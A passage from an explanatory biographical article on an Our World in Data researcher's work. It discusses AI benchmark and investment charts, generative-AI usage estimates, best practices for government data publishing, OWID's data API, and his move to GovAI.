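| C | 80% | 90% | 95% | +50 | +100 |

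Tests A and C have the same human score and the same latest AI score, but AI seems to be much further ahead on C because the first system to take it was already good. The zero line is just as arbitrary, because it depends on who the people were. If specialists had taken test A and scored 95%, AI would only have matched them.

Every test of this kind also has a maximum score. On test A, no system can score above +20, however capable it becomes. Once the best models are near the maximum, the line flattens, and a reader could easily mistake the test's limit for a slowdown in AI. Small gains near the top can also hide real progress, since a model that improves from 98% to 99% has halved its mistakes but gained only one point. Some of the remaining mistakes may even be errors in the answer key.

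Harder tests only postpone the problem until models reach the top of those too. Another approach is to time skilled people on a range of tasks, then find the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This measure has no fixed maximum, but somebody has to keep devising longer tasks and paying people to do them. Neither approach fully shows whether a model that does well on tests will do well at a job, where the instructions are vaguer and nobody has prepared a correct answer.

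### Investment

Our World in Data's investment charts use data from outside providers. It has listed two titled *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence*, one with data from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, and one with data from NetBase Quid, a data company. Their totals may differ because each provider has to decide which companies count as AI companies. If an online shop raises money and uses AI to recommend products, one provider might include the whole sum and another none of it.

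Our World in Data's *Annual global corporate investment in artificial intelligence, by type* adjusts the figures for inflation. If prices rise by 20% between two years, $10 billion in the first year counts as $12 billion in the second year's money. This makes the years comparable in general purchasing power but not in computing power, because the same investment buys twice the compute if chips give twice as many calculations per dollar.

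Totals of this kind also include takeovers, in which money passes from one set of owners to another and the research budget may not change. Because they are based on deals, they leave out what a large company spends from its own revenue on researchers and data centres. The charts are therefore better evidence of how much investors expect from AI than of how much anyone spends on developing it.

In Our World in Data's March 2023 article, Roser uses the investment figures more boldly, arguing that AI advanced for years with relatively small resources and now has far larger ones, which is one reason to expect rapid development to continue. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on money continuing to buy progress at roughly the old rate, and investment data can't show whether it will. If each improvement takes twice the compute of the last, spending has to keep doubling to maintain the pace,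 unless chips or algorithms improve enough to make up the difference.

The same article originally included a chart of the share of computer science Ph.D.s in the US and Canada who specialised in AI. The source stopped updating the figure, so in August 2024 OWID replaced it with the total number of AI Ph.D. graduates. Unlike the share, the total can rise simply because more people study computer science.

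### Who uses AI

A newer Our World in Data chart, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), republishes Microsoft's estimates for people aged 15 to 64. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or other content. The data so far cover the two halves of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

The figures come from Microsoft's software, not a survey. The software records whether people visit any of 19 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Google Gemini. Microsoft can observe this directly mainly on Windows computers and tablets. It then scales the numbers up to whole countries, adjusting for how common these devices are, how much people use the internet on their phones, and how many users share data with the company.

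The estimates are probably best where Windows computers are common. The estimates depend heavily on the adjustments where most people have only a phone. When Microsoft has too little data for a country, it uses the regional average. Several countries in sub-Saharan Africa therefore have exactly the same value, and comparing two of them may teach a reader nothing about either.

One visit counts as much as daily use. Microsoft excludes people with under 90 minutes of recorded activity a month, but that includes everything they do on the device, not just their use of AI. A country where most people have tried a chatbot once could therefore rank above one where fewer people use it all day at work. OWID explains all these limits beside the chart, much as it explained the differences between countries' COVID-19 tests.

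### The case for public engagement

The topic page also argues that AI already affects what people see, believe and do, and that steady advances and rising investment will make it more powerful. Many experts think there is a real chance of human-level AI within the following decades, and some expect it much sooner. Because the possible benefits and harms are both extraordinarily large, the page argues, the technology should concern everyone, but decisions about it are "left to a small group of entrepreneurs and engineers". The authors say they want to help change this by supporting a wider public conversation.

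The forecast is the most dated part. OWID's article on what AI experts expect was published on 7 February 2023, so it was almost four years old by late 2026. An older version of the introduction contains the same forecast in nearly the same words, so the authors have revised the passage's style more than its content.

The complaint about entrepreneurs and engineers is fair but somewhat overstated, because governments were already involved before the page existed. GovAI, for example, sent the European Commission recommendations on its AI plans in 2020. Being informed is also very different from having a say. Zhang's findings suggest that most Americans already wanted AI to be carefully managed in 2019, and the page doesn't explain how better-informed citizens would get this. Good data would at least help them judge what companies and politicians tell them.

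This is a joint position, written as "we", and it may have started with Roser. He makes the same argument in the first person in Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, from December 2022, which also mentions the "entrepreneurs and engineers" and the "status quo" that the public should change. Giattino is credited on the joint version. His author page lists 12 pieces, and the topic page is the only one about AI. The topic page links to six longer articles, but none of them are on his author page, so their forecasts and warnings are not evidence of what he himself expects from AI.

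## What did he do after research, and where does he work now?

Giattino moved from research to the operations team at Our World in Data (OWID) in 2023 or later, then led its communications until he left in 2026. OWID lists these roles in order but doesn't date the moves, so the best evidence for the dates is old copies of its staff list.

In one copy, Our World in Data (OWID) still lists him as a researcher, alongside an HR manager who joined in 2023. OWID hasn't described what he did on the operations team, which handles HR, finance and administration. He probably took over the communications job from Matt Munday, who was OWID's Communications and Outreach Strategy Lead in 2024. The posts that OWID credits to Giattino from November 2024 on are about OWID itself, which suggests that he had changed jobs by about then.

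While Giattino was leading communications, Our World in Data gave his title as Communications & Outreach Manager. Its later list of former staff gives his title as Communications & Outreach Strategy Lead, which was Munday's title. Giattino may have been promoted before he left, or OWID may just have renamed the job. Edouard Mathieu now runs communications, including the social media accounts and newsletters, so Giattino's job probably covered those too.

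### Seven ways to publish data better

The earliest work that OWID credits to him after 2023 is a peer-reviewed article published in *Lancet Public Health* on 1 May 2024. *Best practices for government agencies to publish data* (Herre, Rodés-Guirao et al., 2024) makes seven recommendations to governments, based on OWID's trouble with their COVID-19 figures. OWID announced the article the same day in a short post, *Key lessons from our work on the COVID-19 pandemic are now published*. Giattino is the fifth of nine authors, and his share of the work is unclear.

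Early in the pandemic, several countries had no testing data, so people couldn't tell whether a low case count meant few infections or few tests. Later, when tests were plentiful, governments could have regularly tested a representative sample of the population. Herre and colleagues suggest a cheaper guide, the share of tests that come back positive. If 5,000 tests find 500 cases, the share is 10%, and the country is probably missing more infections than one that needed 50,000 tests to find 500. This is a rough guide at best, because the share is the inverse of tests per confirmed case, which was only weakly related to how many cases countries found.

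In 2024, most countries still did not publish hospitalisations and deaths by vaccination status. These invented figures for a country of a million people show what a useful table would need.

| Group | Deaths | People in group | Deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 60 | 900,000 | 6.7 |
| Unvaccinated | 40 | 100,000 | 40 |

The full table shows that unvaccinated people died at six times the rate of vaccinated people. If the ministry published only the deaths, the vaccine would look useless, because most of those who died had taken it. A better table would also separate the age groups, since older people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to die. Chile's health ministry collected data on deaths by number of doses, and its science ministry published them. Herre and colleagues at first credited the health ministry with both, and *Correction to Lancet Public Health 2024;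 9* (2024) fixed the error.

Vaccination figures were hard to compare across countries because "vaccinated" meant at least one dose in some and every required dose in others. OWID sometimes recalculated the figures, but then they no longer matched the official ones. In other cases it kept the two measures separate, so that readers could at least compare countries that used the same one. Herre and colleagues want international health agencies to recommend common definitions. That seems right, because a ministry can't make its figures comparable on its own.

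Agencies should document the data they publish. Those that released figures only on social media had little room to explain them, so OWID had to write and ask. Many agencies also failed to make clear that their death counts covered only confirmed deaths. News outlets then treated the countries with the most confirmed deaths as the worst hit, regardless of how much each one tested. Malaysia's health ministry documented its data well, describing every variable and how it had processed the data.

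Agencies should publish data often and promptly. In a fast-moving pandemic, this means daily, at least for the most important figures. Argentina and South Korea eventually did this for vaccinations. The newest figures are often incomplete, a drawback Herre and colleagues don't discuss, so an agency that publishes faster will have to revise more and needs to warn people about it.

Data should stay in one place, with new figures added at the same web address as the old ones instead of replacing them. Some governments announced their numbers in videos, so researchers had to check the accounts several times a day and watch each new video. Others used a single website but kept changing the file's address, so OWID had to find the new address and adapt its code each time. Italy published its data on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and files, from early in the pandemic.

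Herre and colleagues prefer data in formats that a computer can read, such as CSV, a plain text file with commas between the columns. Some agencies posted screenshots of spreadsheets, and many used PDF files, which someone had to copy out by hand or put through text-recognition software. A computer-readable file can still be bad, as in this invented example.

| Date | Vaccinated |
|---|---|
| 3/4/21 | 1.2m |
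| 4/4/21 | 1.25m (prov.) |

The first date is 3 April to a British reader and 4 March to an American one. A program can't add up "1.2m" and "1.25m (prov.)" without extra instructions, and nobody can tell how many doses "vaccinated" means. A better version would be:

| date | people_vaccinated | people_fully_vaccinated | total_doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-04-03 | 1200000 | 400000 | 1600000 |
| 2021-04-04 | 1250000 | 420000 | 1670000 |

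The dates follow ISO 8601, an international standard that puts the year first. The extra columns also help people find typing mistakes. If everyone gets a two-dose vaccine, the total doses column must equal the sum of the two columns before it, so a mistake in any of the three would show up.

Many governments never said whether others could reuse their figures. OWID assumed it could, and used them, and no government objected. A licence allowing reuse with credit would have removed the doubt and might have encouraged more people to use the data.

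Herre and colleagues say that Italy and Malaysia came close to following all seven practices. They argue that most of the practices are cheap, though poorly funded agencies may not be able to collect everything relevant. Agencies often made the changes OWID suggested, so the nine authors think the agencies had simply not considered them before. This may be too hopeful, because the agencies that dealt with OWID were probably the more willing ones, and a government that wanted to hide a bad outbreak would have had no reason to take the advice. The article also doesn't give the number of countries that followed each practice.

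### The Chart Data API

OWID's next change to its own site followed several of the same principles. OWID announced it on 21 November 2024 in *We've made it much easier to reuse our data*. Readers could already download data from the site, as the data visualisation website FlowingData (2024) pointed out that day. OWID had improved the download and added a way for programs to fetch the data.

The improved download is a zip file containing a CSV file with the numbers, which opens in Excel, and a README file that explains them in plain language. A third file holds much the same explanations in a form that programs can read. These explanations, called metadata, cover the units, the source, the date of the last update and known problems. For example, a user of COVID-19 testing data needs to know whether a country counted PCR tests, antibody tests or both.

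Readers can download all the data behind a chart or only the data shown on screen. For a line chart, the on-screen data covers the countries and years they have selected. For a map, it covers every country but only one year, so anyone studying a trend needs the full data.

The Chart Data API is for programmers. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules by which one program requests something from another. Here, a program can get the numbers behind any chart by adding ".csv" to the chart's web address. Further settings in the address limit the countries and years.

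Christoph Scheuch built a package that uses the API from R, a programming language popular with statisticians. An example on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, fetches US life expectancy from 1970 to 1980 with one line of code. In *Download the World in Data*, Downey (2024) used the API from Python to get monthly US temperatures for a workshop on time series.

The API's main advantage is that a programmer can rerun an analysis when OWID updates a chart, without downloading anything by hand. But the results can then change without the programmer noticing. For instance, OWID replaced its method for estimating expected deaths in September 2021. A program that kept fetching the newest excess deaths across such a change would have mixed results from two methods. Anyone who relies on the API should save a dated copy of the data and check the metadata.

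OWID credits Giattino on the announcement, which is no evidence that he helped to build the API.

### How a journalist used the data

Giattino's other posts from this time are mostly about Roser, OWID's founder. One from January 2025 introduces a video in which Roser talks about the project. Giattino wrote another, dated 10 February 2025, with Angela Wenham, Roser's executive assistant, to report that Roser had received an honorary doctorate and a German peace prize. Our World in Data credits them both, but Giattino's profile omits the post, so the profile's list of his work is incomplete.

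Our World in Data (OWID) names Giattino as the only author of a more substantial piece, *How a data journalist at The Economist, Sondre Solstad, uses Our World*, published on 28 April 2025. OWID interviewed Solstad for it about an April 2023 article on food and climate change. Solstad had come across OWID charts of the carbon footprint of foods per calorie and per gram of protein, and hadn't seen such data before. After looking through OWID's interactive tool on the environmental impact of food, Solstad downloaded the numbers and compared each food with a banana.

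The comparison is a simple ratio:

banana score = emissions from the food ÷ emissions from the same amount of banana

The result depends on what "amount" means. In an invented example, a kilogram of bananas causes 1 kilogram of emissions and contains 1,000 calories, while a kilogram of another food causes 4 kilograms and contains 5,000 calories. The other food scores 4 by weight but only 0.8 by calories, because 1,000 calories of it cause 0.8 kilograms of emissions. This difference shows why data per calorie gave Solstad a new angle.

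The article won a Royal Statistical Society award for data visualisation in 2024. Solstad told OWID that without such easy access to the data, "I probably wouldn't have written this article". This is a stronger claim than that the access saved time, and Solstad is the person best placed to know. But this is a single case that OWID chose to publish, with Solstad's approval of the text. It also isn't evidence for the value of the new downloads or the API, which came out a year and a half after the article.

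OWID said it had also learned of ways to improve but didn't list them. It asked other journalists to get in touch, so the interview was partly research into what its users need.

### The move to GovAI

Giattino left OWID in 2026. GovAI's team page now lists him as Communications Strategist. The month he moved and his reasons aren't public.

He worked at GovAI before joining OWID. GovAI had seven core researchers in 2019 and now lists about 60 staff, not counting affiliates. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as the year before. It moved its British office from Oxford to London in April 2025 and planned to open another office in Washington, DC.

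GovAI describes its mission as helping decision-makers "navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI". As part of that work, Luca Righetti estimated in a 2025 report how much AI might add to the risk of bioterrorism. If AI enabled many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack, the yearly chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%. Righetti estimated that this would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Dividing that by the 0.85-percentage-point increase gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Outside reviewers arrived at similar middle estimates, but all the forecasts were very uncertain.

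Other GovAI work is closer to what Giattino covered at OWID. Its researchers have forecast how many AI models will exceed various levels of training compute by 2028, and helped build a database of more than 200 surveys of public opinion on AI. They also advise governments and help AI companies with the frameworks they use to decide when a system is too risky.

GovAI also trains people for the field, mainly through three-month fellowships. In 2025 it received 18,000 applications and took either 74 or 81 fellows (its annual report gives both numbers). About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. According to GovAI's job advertisement *Talent Program Manager*, the fellowship had grown to two groups of 60 to 70 people a year by autumn 2026.

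GovAI's team page gives Giattino's job title but doesn't describe his work. He is the only person there with "communications" in his title. In its annual report, GovAI said that in 2026 it would update its branding, its website and the ways it gets its research to decision-makers. It didn't name him, but a communications strategist who arrived that year would presumably work on this. The job advertisement lists communications leads among the experienced people the field needs most. Giattino already had a background in AI governance, which the advertisement says people with such skills often lack.
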